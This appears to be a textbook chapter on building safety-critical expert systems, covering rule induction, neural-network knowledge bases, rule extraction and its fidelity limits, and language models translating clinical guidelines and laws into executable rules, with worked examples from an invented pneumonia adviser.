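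### The cost of each kind of error

Webb warned that raw accuracy is often a poor measure of an expert system. He thought sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the system identifies, mattered most where a missed diagnosis has serious consequences and a false alarm does not. For example, the invented rule R3 flags 59 of the 100 patients who died, a sensitivity of 59%, but also flags 111 who lived. Together, the three rules are right for 848 of the 1,000 patients. The pruned tree, which predicts survival for everyone, is right for 900 but has a sensitivity of zero.

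The threshold for calling a leaf high risk reflects how much worse it is to miss a death than to raise a false alarm. If missing a death is k times as bad, calling a leaf high risk does less expected harm when the leaf's death rate exceeds 1/(1 + k). The 10% threshold corresponds to k = 9. A hospital may well think that a missed death is far worse than nine unnecessary nights on a ward, and it can raise k to make the adviser more cautious.

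For R2, this caution has the opposite of its intended effect. Once k passes 19, the threshold falls below 5%, and R1 starts to class its 800 patients as high risk. R2's death rate is only 3.3%, so R2 continues to class its patients as low risk until k reaches 29. Between those values, the only patients the adviser classes as low risk are asthmatics with dangerously low blood pressure. Error costs change how cautiously the system acts on the death rates in the table, but they cannot correct a misleading death rate.

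### Letting an expert steer

Webb's own program, the Knowledge Factory, lets an expert work with the learning algorithm directly. The expert marks each rule as good, revisable or bad. The algorithm never changes a good rule, may alter a revisable one and deletes a bad one, but it cannot mark a rule as good itself. Beside each rule, the screen lists the cases it covers correctly, those it covers wrongly and those it should cover but misses. An expert who dislikes a rule but cannot say how to fix it can point to a case and ask for a version that includes or excludes it.

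The program also offers alternative rules. Webb noticed that learning systems regularly have to choose arbitrarily among rules that fit the data equally well. In one of his examples, 32,768 versions of a single rule covered the same positive cases and no additional negative ones. Suppose that no patient in the pneumonia adviser's records had a systolic pressure between 84 and 97. Every cut-off in that gap sorts the records identically, so a program has no reason to prefer 85 to 96, but a physician does because she knows what happens to patients with pressures in that range.

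There is little evidence that this collaboration produces better knowledge. Webb reports that doctors and financial analysts built successful systems with the program. Sixteen students who used it on an artificial medical problem with 250 cases rated it 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.6 for how easy it was to assess the quality of a single rule. Webb acknowledged that comparisons with other methods were still to come. The "good" label also carries a risk, since it protects an expert's mistake from data that would contradict it.

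### Optimal trees and sets of good models

Work on readable rules has continued alongside neural networks. Wojtusiak's *AQ21 User's Guide* describes AQ21, a later member of Michalski's family that is still designed to produce accurate rules that are easy to understand. Decision trees have changed more. ID3 and C4.5 are greedy with good reason, because Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the tree with the fewest tests on average is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Since the late 2010s, however, faster computers and better search methods have made it possible to find provably best trees for many tables of moderate size.

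These programs minimise an explicit quantity, typically

(cost of errors per case) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is the price of an extra leaf. They avoid examining every tree by discarding whole families once they can prove that no member will beat the best tree found so far. CORELS, a program from 2017, applies the same idea to rule lists, in which the first rule that matches a case decides it. "Best" here means best on the training table for the chosen costs and λ, so a provably optimal tree can still be unsafe.

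Speed remains the main limitation of methods that find optimal decision trees. In 2025 Varun Babbar, Hayden McTavish, Cynthia Rudin and Margo Seltzer introduced SPLIT, which searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves. They reported that it ran orders of magnitude faster than optimal methods with almost no loss in performance. They also extended it to compute sets of nearly optimal trees.

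Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The idea generalises Webb's observation about single rules. The older programs return only one tree, so the user doesn't learn that others did almost as well. Given the whole set, an expert can discard the members that break a safety constraint and choose among the rest.

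The pneumonia table is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose each missed death counts as 9 and each false alarm as 1. The tree behind R1 to R3 misses 41 deaths and raises 111 false alarms, for a weighted error of 480. A simpler tree that tests only blood pressure, and classifies everyone with low pressure as high risk, misses 40 deaths and raises 140 false alarms, for a weighted error of 500. The second tree is about 4% worse, so a search for all trees within 5% of the best would return both. It becomes the best tree if the penalty per leaf, λ, is more than 0.02. If the hospital chooses the simpler tree, it removes R2, keeps S1 and catches one more death, but classifies 29 more survivors as high risk.

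## Using neural networks in an expert system

Rule induction produces rules that a physician can read and reject. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, which are much harder to review, but it often gives more accurate answers and works well with unreliable measurements. A network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, called the bias, the unit switches on and passes a signal to the units after it. A training algorithm runs the network on recorded cases and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

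An expert system can use a neural network in three ways. The network can replace written rules, supply facts to them, or start as a copy of an expert's rules and change through training.

### A network in place of the rules

*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, a program that uses a neural network as its knowledge base. "Connectionist" is an older word for methods based on neural networks. MACIE stores the network as a table of whole numbers, which a separate inference engine uses to draw conclusions, choose the next question and justify its answers. Gallant gives a small example with three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, and three yes-or-no inputs, V1 to V3.

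| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

An input counts as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is unknown. For each conclusion, the engine multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and the constant, and then picks the conclusion with the highest total. If the user has said only that V2 is true, the totals are 1 for G1, −3 for G2 and 4 for G3. G3 leads G2 by 7, and knowing V1 and V3 could change that gap by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so the engine can already rule out G2. It then asks about V3, and concludes G1 if V3 is true and G3 if it is false.

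MACIE justifies its conclusions with if-then rules, and Gallant found it amusing that the knowledge base contains no such rules. This network is small enough that we can find a complete and exact set of rules by trying all eight combinations of inputs. The twelve numbers in the table are equivalent to three rules: if V3 is true, conclude G1; if V2 is true and V3 is false, conclude G3; if both are false, conclude G2. V1 makes no difference once V2 and V3 are known, which is hard to guess from the weights in its column. But the number of combinations doubles with each added input, and 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion.

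Gallant's main demonstration was a network that diagnoses faults in a comical lemonade factory, which runs on hydrogen and oxygen. Eight instruments, each wrong between 5% and 25% of the time, help to distinguish eight faults from normal operation. To make the training program treat a hydrogen problem as 20 times as important as normal operation, he presented it 20 times as often. The network scored about 810 out of 1,000 on new noisy cases weighted in the same way. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 513. Gallant doubted that anyone could build a comparable system by hand.

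He also noted that the network diagnoses a hydrogen problem when both hydrogen gauges read normal, as long as the other readings fit. By his own figures, this appears to be a mistake, because a broken fuel cell would produce the same readings. Both gauges would miss a real hydrogen problem in 0.15 × 0.25, or about 4%, of cases, and both would correctly read normal in about 64% of fuel cell faults. Weighted by importance, the hydrogen problem scores 20 × 0.0375 = 0.75 and the fuel cell fault 2 × 0.6375 = 1.28. The error is on the cautious side, since hydrogen is the greater danger, but the technician would go to the wrong part of the plant. A reviewer would have trouble finding this error in a table of 81 whole numbers.

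*A Connectionist Expert System that Actually Works*, by Bradshaw, Fozzard and Ceci, compares a neural network with an existing rule-based system for forecasting solar flares. The rule-based system, THEO, had about 700 rules, took more than a person-year to build, and forecast flares as well as a skilled human forecaster. The team built their network, TheoNet, in less than a week, training it on about 500 cases and testing it on about 500 others. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, TheoNet scored 0.71, 0.78 and 0.90 for the three classes of flare, from weakest to strongest, while THEO scored 0.68, 0.70 and 0.78. The test data included only four flares of the strongest class, so the comparison for that class means little.

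TheoNet still relied on expert knowledge, because its inputs were the ten categories of sunspot data that THEO already used. It could not explain its forecasts, so it was not an expert system by Michie's definition, which requires explanation on demand. Bradshaw and colleagues hoped to find something like THEO's rules in the network's internal units, but they had not yet looked.

### A network that supplies facts

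Expert systems sometimes need facts that are hard to establish by rules. The invented pneumonia adviser might contain the rule "if both lungs show shadowing, then the risk class is high", but nobody can write if-then rules that recognise shadowing in an X-ray image. A network trained on labelled images can supply this fact, and the inference engine then treats it like any other entry in the patient's record. A reviewer can read every rule and trace each conclusion to the facts behind it. She can also test the network separately by comparing its readings with those of radiologists, but she cannot see how it arrived at a reading.

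A correct rule can still fail if the network gives it wrong facts. If the network misses shadowing in 10% of the patients who have it, the rule will not fire for those patients. If a rule needs two facts and the network gets each right 90% of the time, independently, both will be right only 81% of the time. Many networks also produce an answer for any image, even a blank one. The builder has to give the network a way to report that it has no reading, or the adviser may break S3, the constraint on missing measurements.

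Zaki, in *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications*, used this arrangement for robots that inspect their surroundings. The knowledge base was an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. It could not supply some facts that matter for safety, such as the health of the robot's battery, so Zaki proposed that learned models estimate them from sensor data and enter the results as facts. He tested the idea on 214 samples of glass, described mainly by their chemical content. A neural network identified the type of glass correctly in 67.8% of cases, and J48, a version of C4.5, in 66.8%. With either model, the ontology would receive a wrong fact about one time in three. Choosing the network would add one percentage point of accuracy but lose J48's readable tree, which Zaki could turn into rules for the ontology with some human help.

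The damage from a wrong suggestion also depends on how the rules use it. AlphaGeometry2, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, combines a language model with a rule-based engine that proves geometry theorems. The language model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and the engine derives what follows from them. The system solved 42 of the 50 International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 (84%), compared with 54% for its predecessor. A poor suggestion wastes time but cannot make a proof invalid, because the engine checks every step. The pneumonia adviser has no such protection, because none of its rules can correct the network if it wrongly classifies the lungs as clear.

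### Starting from an expert's rules

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin wanted to combine the knowledge experts could state with what could be learned from recorded cases. Their system, KBANN, translates an expert's rules into a neural network that gives the same answers, then trains the network on cases. A separate program can then extract rules from the trained network. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN in detail.

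The translation gives each conclusion its own unit. Conditions that must be true get a weight of 4, and conditions that must be false get −4. If a rule has P conditions that must be true, the bias is (P − ½) × 4. The unit subtracts the bias from its weighted total to get a net input x, and outputs 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This output is close to 1 when x is large and close to 0 when x is very negative.

Take the rule "A if B and C and not D". For the invented adviser, let it stand for "the risk class is low if oxygen is normal and blood pressure is not low and breathing is not fast". Two conditions must be true, so the bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6 and

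x = 4B + 4C − 4D − 6

where each letter is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. When the whole rule holds, x = 2 and the output is 0.88. When exactly one condition fails, x = −2 and the output is 0.12.

Now suppose that training changes the weights to 6.5, 1 and −4 and leaves the bias at 6.

| Patient | x before training | x after training |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 2 | 1.5 |
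| Blood pressure is low, others hold | −2 | 0.5 |
| Oxygen is low, others hold | −2 | −5 |
| Breathing is fast, others hold | −2 | −2.5 |

The unit now has a positive net input for a patient with low blood pressure. The 40-year-old man whom the three hand-written rules misclassified would come out as low risk again if his oxygen was normal. Training has removed the expert's requirement for normal blood pressure, so the network breaks S1. This could happen because few patients in the records had low blood pressure and otherwise normal readings, or because of confounding by treatment.

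KBANN also connects each unit to inputs that the expert did not mention. These connections start with weights near zero, so that training can add conditions as well as remove them. Towell and Shavlik tried penalizing changes to the original weights, which makes the trained network easier to interpret, but they did not use this penalty in the experiments they reported in that paper.

They tested KBANN on two problems in DNA analysis. The first was to recognise promoters, short sequences that mark where a gene begins. They had 53 promoters, 53 other sequences and 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters, so they were right only half the time, but they were still a useful starting point. With about 15 training examples, KBANN's error rate was within five percentage points of its rate with all 80. An ordinary network needed more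 than 50 examples to come that close to its own best result. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins genetic material. With few examples, KBANN again did much better than an ordinary network, but with the largest training set it did about two percentage points worse, possibly because the expert's rules held it back.

The advantage with few examples is important in a safety-related system because dangerous conditions are often rare. An expert's rule can cover a kind of patient who hardly appears in the records. However, ordinary training can change that rule, so the builder needs to check whether the trained network still follows it.

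### Extracting rules from the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared two ways of doing this. A SUBSET algorithm searches each unit for combinations of inputs that switch it on whatever the other inputs are. In the trained unit above, B alone contributes 6.5, which exceeds the bias of 6. If D is also true, the total falls to 2.5, or 3.5 with C, so D must be false. C cannot change the outcome. The algorithm therefore returns "A if B and not D", and a physician who compares this with the original rule will see that the blood pressure condition is missing.

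The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of connections, so practical versions have to limit the search. Even with this limit, SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter problem. Few reviewers could understand the network as a whole from a list that long.

Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, produces rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". It sorts the connections to each unit into groups with similar weights and gives every connection in a group the group's average weight. Then it removes groups that make no difference, retrains the biases and writes out the rules. Suppose a unit has three connections with weights near 6.1, four with weights near 1.1, and a bias of 11. One heavy connection and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the bias, while two heavy ones exceed it with 12.2. The light connections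 therefore never change the result, and the rule is "if at least 2 of these 3 conditions are true".

For the promoter problem, MofN reduced a network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules. Some were hard to read because their conditions still carried numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky". But the nine rules clearly showed that, after training, the network entirely ignored the expert rules' requirement that the DNA have a particular twist, called its conformation.

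Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had supposed, and noted that another learning program had dropped the same rules and a third rarely used them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three programs learned from the same small collection of promoters and could all have dropped a condition that matters only in cases missing from that collection. A biologist can test the idea in the laboratory, but a hospital that finds its blood pressure condition missing should put it back unless there is a clinical reason to leave it out.

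### Extracting rules by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN. Unlike MofN, which needs a network that started from rules, TREPAN can use any network that produces an output for a given case. It grows a decision tree much as C4.5 does, but it uses the network as what Michie calls the oracle, learning from the network's outputs instead of the recorded outcomes.

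Ordinary decision trees have very few cases left near the bottom. TREPAN avoids this weakness by generating as many new cases as it needs and using the network to classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real and invented cases before choosing each split. It draws the value of each attribute separately, based on the range and frequency of values in the training data, so some invented patients will have combinations of readings that no real patient has.

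TREPAN decides which part of the tree to expand next by calculating, for each node n,

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. This is a sensible way to improve the tree as a whole, but it gives rare cases low priority. Suppose that 40% of patients reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 98% of the time, and that 1% reach another, where it agrees only half the time. The scores are 0.008 and 0.005, so TREPAN works on the common patients first. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 internal nodes, and with such a limit the algorithm may never get to the rare patients.

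They tested TREPAN on four problems and measured how well the trees did on cases that neither the network nor the tree had seen.

| Problem | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | Agreement with the network | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
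| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. They were more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, although for promoters the difference could have been due to chance. They were also smaller, but a single TREPAN split can list several conditions, and for heart disease TREPAN's trees used slightly more conditions in total than C4.5's.

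### Fidelity and what it leaves out

Fidelity is the share of cases in which extracted rules give the same answer as the network they describe. At 95% fidelity, the rules and the network disagree in 500 of 10,000 cases, and these may be concentrated in one group of patients. In the invented hospital, a fifth of patients have low blood pressure, or 2,000 out of 10,000. If all 500 disagreements fell among them, fidelity would be 95% overall but only 75% for these patients, who are in the most danger.

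Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples and separated the cases that the network got right from those it got wrong.

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

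The MofN figures for splice junctions imply that the network was wrong in about 3% of cases. In 10,000 similar cases it would make about 300 errors, and the rules would reproduce only about 100 of them. Even an expert reviewer could not find the other 200 by studying the rules.

The promoter result is more extreme. The rules were right on 90% of the network's errors. A sequence either is a promoter or is not, so whenever the rules disagree with a wrong network, they are right. The figure probably rests on few cases, because networks usually learned the promoter examples almost perfectly. But there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because extraction discards small weights and irregularities that often cause a network's odd mistakes. The rules then describe a tidier and safer system than the network actually in use.

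### Analysing hazards on the extracted rules

Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin at the University of York proposed to build a safety argument on hybrid networks like KBANN. They observed that industry mostly limited neural networks to giving advice, because nobody could argue convincingly that a network was safe in a more responsible role. Other approaches, including ensembles of diverse networks, treated each network as a black box. Kurd, Kelly and Austin wanted an argument about what the network does internally, and they set out four safety criteria for the network to meet.

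In their development cycle, engineers carry out the hazard analysis on rules and leave the learning to the network:

1. Experts write down the rules they know, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, and engineers identify the hazards that the system could contribute to.
2. Engineers analyse how each rule could lead to a hazard, correct or add rules where necessary, and translate the result into a network.
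3. The network learns from cases and may add units for new rules. Between rounds of training, engineers extract the rules and check them for hazards. If they find one, they change the rules by hand or prepare new training cases.
4. When performance is good enough, engineers extract the rules again and decide which further changes would be safe.
5. They put the approved rules back into the network, which may continue to learn in use, but only within limits that follow from step 4.

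One strength of the proposal is that physicians can carry out a hazard analysis on "the risk class is low if oxygen is normal and breathing is not fast" much more easily than on the weights 6.5, 1 and −4. In the worked example, step 3 would reveal the missing blood pressure condition before the adviser was used on a patient. The cycle also allows the rules to cover only part of the task, as long as that part is safe. But people must be able to review the rules repeatedly, which is realistic for nine rules but not for 322.

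### Whether the argument applies to the network

Suppose the physicians have checked that the extracted rules satisfy S1, meaning that they never class a patient with low blood pressure as low risk. If the network breaks S1 for a patient, it must disagree with the rules about that patient, so the share of patients for whom it breaks S1 cannot exceed the share on which the two disagree. With a fidelity of 95%, that is at most 500 in 10,000, provided that the adviser's future patients resemble those on whom the hospital measured fidelity. This upper limit is useful, but it does not establish that the adviser satisfies S1, which allows no violations.

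Extracted rules can disagree with the network even when extraction seems to have gone well. One reason is that many small weights can add up. When one condition of a translated KBANN rule fails, the unit's net input is −2. In the promoter network, every sequence switches on 57 inputs. If each contributed 0.04 through connections that the rule leaves out, together they would add about 2.3, enough to switch on the unit even though a condition had failed. Towell and Shavlik named the combined effect of such connections as the usual source of error in extracted rules.

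A unit's output can also fall well between 0 and 1, but both of Towell and Shavlik's extraction methods assume that it is close to one or the other. The trained unit in the worked example gives an output of 0.62 for a patient with low blood pressure. Suppose two units with this output feed a third that KBANN built to require both, with weights of 4 and a bias of 6. The extracted rules treat both conditions as true and conclude that the third unit is on. Its actual net input is 4 × 0.62 + 4 × 0.62 − 6, or about −1, so it stays off. The rules together predict the wrong answer, even though each is correct when read alone. If the third unit were meant to raise an alarm, a safety analysis based on these rules would wrongly conclude that the alarm goes off in this case.

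Finally, a unit's label may no longer be accurate after training. KBANN names the extracted rules using the expert's original terms, which assumes that training has not changed their meanings. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable, but warned that if a network lacks a necessary term, training will change the meaning of an existing one. A unit labelled "breathing is strained" might come to respond to age as well, and a physician who relied on the label would then analyse the wrong hazard.

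The limits on learning in step 5 can close some of these gaps. To keep the rule "A if B and C and not D" with a bias of 6, the weights w_B, w_C and w_D have to satisfy four conditions:

- w_B + w_C > 6, so the unit switches on when the rule holds.
- w_B < 6, so B is not enough without C.
- w_C < 6, so C is not enough without B.
- w_B + w_C + w_D < 6, so D switches the unit off.

The change to 6.5 breaks the second limit, and a training program that enforced the limits would have prevented it. The builder must also limit the total contribution of all the other connections and keep outputs close enough to 0 or 1. This leaves little for the network to learn, because with any weights that satisfy all four limits, it gives the same answer as the original rule. Engineers can let it learn more by deciding in advance which of the rule's conditions training may remove. If the physicians agree that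 the breathing condition is optional, the program can drop the fourth limit and keep the other three.

A simpler solution is to run the extracted rules and leave the network out of the finished system. The safety analysis then applies to exactly what the hospital uses, and fidelity no longer matters for the argument. In tests, the MofN rules were about as accurate as their networks on new DNA sequences, and the TREPAN trees lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. These problems had at most a few dozen attributes, however, and a network that reads X-ray images has no comparably short description. For such a network, the builder needs evidence about the network itself, from testing or mathematical proof.

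## Using language models to write the knowledge base

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Its weights are as hard to review as those of a network that classifies X-ray images, but its output is text. A builder can therefore ask it for if-then rules, an ontology or individual facts, and load these into a conventional inference engine. If the model takes no part in later decisions, an expert can read all the knowledge the finished system uses.

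A language model can translate a document, such as a clinical guideline or a regulation, into rules, or extract facts from many texts. It can also write down what it learned in training, without a source document.

A hospital could instead skip the rules and ask the model about each patient. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this approach on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The team ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. A month later, the model with the same name got most of those cases right. Anyone who had tested it in March was therefore using a different system in April without knowing it, whereas a file of rules changes only when someone edits it.

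Simpson and colleagues had a language model write the rules and a logic solver run them. The solver matched the expected answers in all 225 scenarios. They attribute this match to the solver following its rules exactly, so the result is not evidence that a language model translates real laws correctly. They work for Aethis, the company deploying the system.

### From a guideline to rules

Engineers used to translate guidelines by hand into formats such as the Arden Syntax and PROforma, which Fox helped to develop. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) traces this work back to the 1990s. With a language model, the procedure has six steps:

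1. An engineer splits the source into passages, keeping each recommendation together with any definition, footnote or amendment that changes its meaning.
2. The model drafts a rule for each recommendation, stating which patients it covers, its conditions, the action and the exceptions.
3. The engineer links each rule to the number and version of its passage.
4. A compiler checks the grammar of the rules, and the inference engine loads them.
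5. The engineer runs test cases whose answers a clinician has worked out from the guideline without seeing the rules.
6. An expert compares each rule with its passage and either signs it off or sends it back.

*MedGuideX* (2026) describes a pipeline that automates much of the work of turning guidelines into code. A language model extracts the recommendations and turns each into a decision tree. A model then checks that the tree is complete, that every branch ends in an output and that the guideline supports every variable. Finally, the pipeline compiles the tree into a Python function and runs it on sample inputs.

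### A dropped "unless"

Suppose the invented pneumonia adviser follows a guideline, also invented, with this sentence: "Class patients with normal blood pressure and normal breathing as low risk, unless they have a weakened immune system." A correct translation is:

- G1: if blood pressure is normal and breathing is normal and the patient does not have a weakened immune system, then the risk class is low.

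But the model might write:

- G2: if blood pressure is normal and breathing is normal, then the risk class is low.

G2 compiles and runs, but it classes a woman with normal readings who is on chemotherapy as low risk. Constraints S1 to S3 do not protect patients like her. If 2 in 100 test patients have a weakened immune system, G2 still gives the same answer as G1 for the other 98.

Linking the rule to its passage doesn't reveal the omission either. Every condition in G2 appears in the sentence, so a reviewer who looks there for support for the rule will find it. This check would expose an invented condition, but to find an omitted one she has to start from the sentence and look for each phrase in the rule. She will then notice that "unless" has no counterpart. An automated check that requires the guideline to support every variable has the same limitation, because an omitted condition leaves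 no variable to check.

For each exception in the source, the engineer can also write two test patients who differ only in whether they meet the exception. G1 applies to only one of them, while G2 applies to both. These test cases must come from the guideline, because if the model derives them from its own rule, they will leave out the immune system too.

### How clinicians judged translated guidelines

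The most detailed recent test on clinical guidelines is *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026). It used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate guidelines from NICE, the body that issues them for England and Wales, into a logic language called answer set programming. The guidelines covered pancreatic and lung cancer. The model listed the medical terms and then the relations between them before writing the rules. The prompts included six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guidelines. Without examples, the model failed to produce valid programs.

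Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original recommendation. They classified each translation as correct, incorrect, missing key information, or containing invented content, and had a separate category for recommendations for which the model had written no rule. Most of the pancreatic cancer translations were correct. For lung cancer, an average of only 54.8% were correct. When the model wrote the lung cancer rules in a single step, the average was 58.2%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

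The model's most common error was leaving out details. For example, a rule might call for "surveillance" without naming the disease, or omit the word "urgent". The model rarely invented details. The pancreatic rules contained one such case, in which it replaced an ordinary CT scan with a special pancreatic one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the stepwise method limits invention because the model has to use the terms it has already listed.

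The reviewers' instructions defined a rule with missing information as "incomplete translation but still clinically effective". This wording may understate how serious omissions are, since a patient with suspected cancer who needs an urgent scan may be harmed by waiting for a routine one. For a safety argument, the clinicians would need to record how each omission could affect a patient.

The team also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient descriptions. About 89% of the system's recommendations were right, and it produced about 77% of those it should have. The descriptions activated only about 64% of the rules, so more than a third had never run successfully. Recommendation 1.1.5 should have applied to seven of the 20 patients, but the system produced it for none of them, which accounts for seven of the 18 recommendations it missed.

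People make translation errors too. The guideline text in one of the six worked examples covers people "aged 60 and over", but the rule beside it requires an age above 60, which excludes people who are exactly 60. The rule also changes "weight loss" to "unexplained weight loss". The model's version of this rule, which Gupta and colleagues print as an illustration, has the correct age limit and does not add "unexplained".

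Running the code does not reveal errors of this kind. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that three of four test translations were accepted as correct but were wrong. One contained a check that was always true. Another measured a satellite's distance along the Earth's surface and ignored its altitude.

Feeding test failures back to the model can help, but the result depends heavily on the model. *Law And Order* (2026) used this method to turn tax forms into programs, which scored from 0% to 100% on tax returns.

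### Exceptions and missing facts

Even a correctly translated exception can fail if the patient's record is incomplete. Answer set programming treats any fact missing from the record as false. If nobody has noted the woman's chemotherapy, the condition "does not have a weakened immune system" counts as true, G1 fires, and the adviser again rates her as low risk. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want clinicians to distinguish absent conditions from unknown ones. For the adviser, this means adding immune status to the required information in S3 and letting G1 fire only if someone has recorded an explicit "no".

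An omitted exception can also affect how the system collects facts. In the NICE project, a language model read each patient's description and listed only the facts that the rules mention. If the model had replaced G1 with G2, no rule would mention the immune system, so the chemotherapy would never enter the patient's structured record. A doctor checking that record to explain a surprising answer would find nothing about the chemotherapy.

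### Missing provisions and disputed readings

The model can also miss an exception because nobody gave it the right text. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, had four language models write programs that decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise in a given year. He compared their decisions with those of a program he had written from his own reading of the law, and with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. The records covered 10,901 company-years. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced these results:

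| Law supplied to the model | Agreement with Bae's reading | Agreement with the companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Agreement with Bae's reading is close to verification, since it measures how closely the model reproduced one interpretation of the law. Agreement with the companies' statements is closer to validation, although companies can misstate their status. Bae's program agreed with those statements in only 89.1% of cases. It lacked data on ownership, which the law also considers, so even a perfect copy of it would give some wrong answers.

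One exception appeared only in the transitional provisions at the end of an amendment. It allowed companies that had qualified under the old rules to keep their status until March 2018. For these companies, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the 2015 reports in 93.5% of cases when the model had received this provision, but in only 34.8% when it had received just the fixed list of main provisions. Bae calls this result exploratory. Across the four models, neither way of selecting provisions was consistently better, because some models had already learned the exception or reached the same answer through another part of the law. But a builder cannot rely on either. If step 1 separates a rule from its exception, the model may correctly translate every passage it receives and still produce an unsafe knowledge base.

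Sometimes the text itself allows two readings. Bae found the transitional provision unclear on whether these companies could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018. The companies' statements favoured his reading in 130 of the 189 company-years where the answer mattered, and a practising lawyer agreed with it, but no court had decided the question. He also cites a study in which legally trained people coded Australian copyright law, and their versions differed unless they had first agreed on key terms.

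Builders can look for such choices by having several models translate the same passage. Vernie and Grabmair (*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, 2026) did this with nine models and ten provisions of EU law, and used a logic solver to find cases where the translations gave different answers. Some translations with almost the same structure differed in many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, and legal commentators also disagree.

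An expert can review such cases much faster than whole sets of rules. But if all nine models omit the same "unless" condition, the comparison will not reveal the omission.

### Extracting facts from many texts

An expert can read a guideline from beginning to end, but she can usually check only a sample of the facts that a program collects from thousands of texts. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was an early large-scale attempt to collect facts this way. Mitchell (2014), in *Never Ending Language Learning*, reports that it had run continuously at Carnegie Mellon University since January 2010. It started with a list of categories and relations and about a dozen examples of each. Every day, it was supposed to extract more facts from the web and learn to read better.

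NELL used the facts it had accepted to learn new ways of finding facts, so its errors could multiply. In NELL's first year, The Escapist reported that the program had classed "persistent cookies", the small files that websites store on a computer, as baked goods. Such a program might then find text about "deleting" cookies, infer that anything people delete is a baked good, and add emails and photographs to the category. These would serve as further examples, and the category would drift away from food. At that time, NELL had collected about 440,000 facts with an accuracy of around 74%, and had no way to unlearn a fact it had accepted.

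Mitchell describes several safeguards against drift. NELL checked that its facts were consistent, for example that only an athlete could play a sport, and that nothing belonged to two mutually exclusive categories. It also limited the number of new beliefs per relation in each round, and people occasionally corrected it. These checks can stop the program from classifying an email as a cake if it already knows that an email is a message, but they cannot detect a wrong drug dose that is still a plausible number.

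A builder who uses a language model for extraction can avoid NELL's feedback loop by not training the model on its own output, but the model may still misread the text. In *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026) had two models answer yes-or-no questions about free-text patient records for a rule engine. One was right 72% of the time and the other 93%.

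Even a much lower error rate can matter if the errors affect the evidence on a disputed point. Bae used a conventional program to extract companies' statements from their annual reports, and an audit found that about 2% of the extracted labels were wrong. Correcting them hardly changed his program's overall agreement, but it shifted the evidence on the disputed grace period from almost evenly split to more than two to one in favour of one side.

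Storing each extracted fact with its source sentence lets a reviewer check whether the program extracted the fact correctly, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the sentence is true. Finding the sentence on ten websites adds little evidence if nine of them copied it from the tenth.

### Facts from the model's memory

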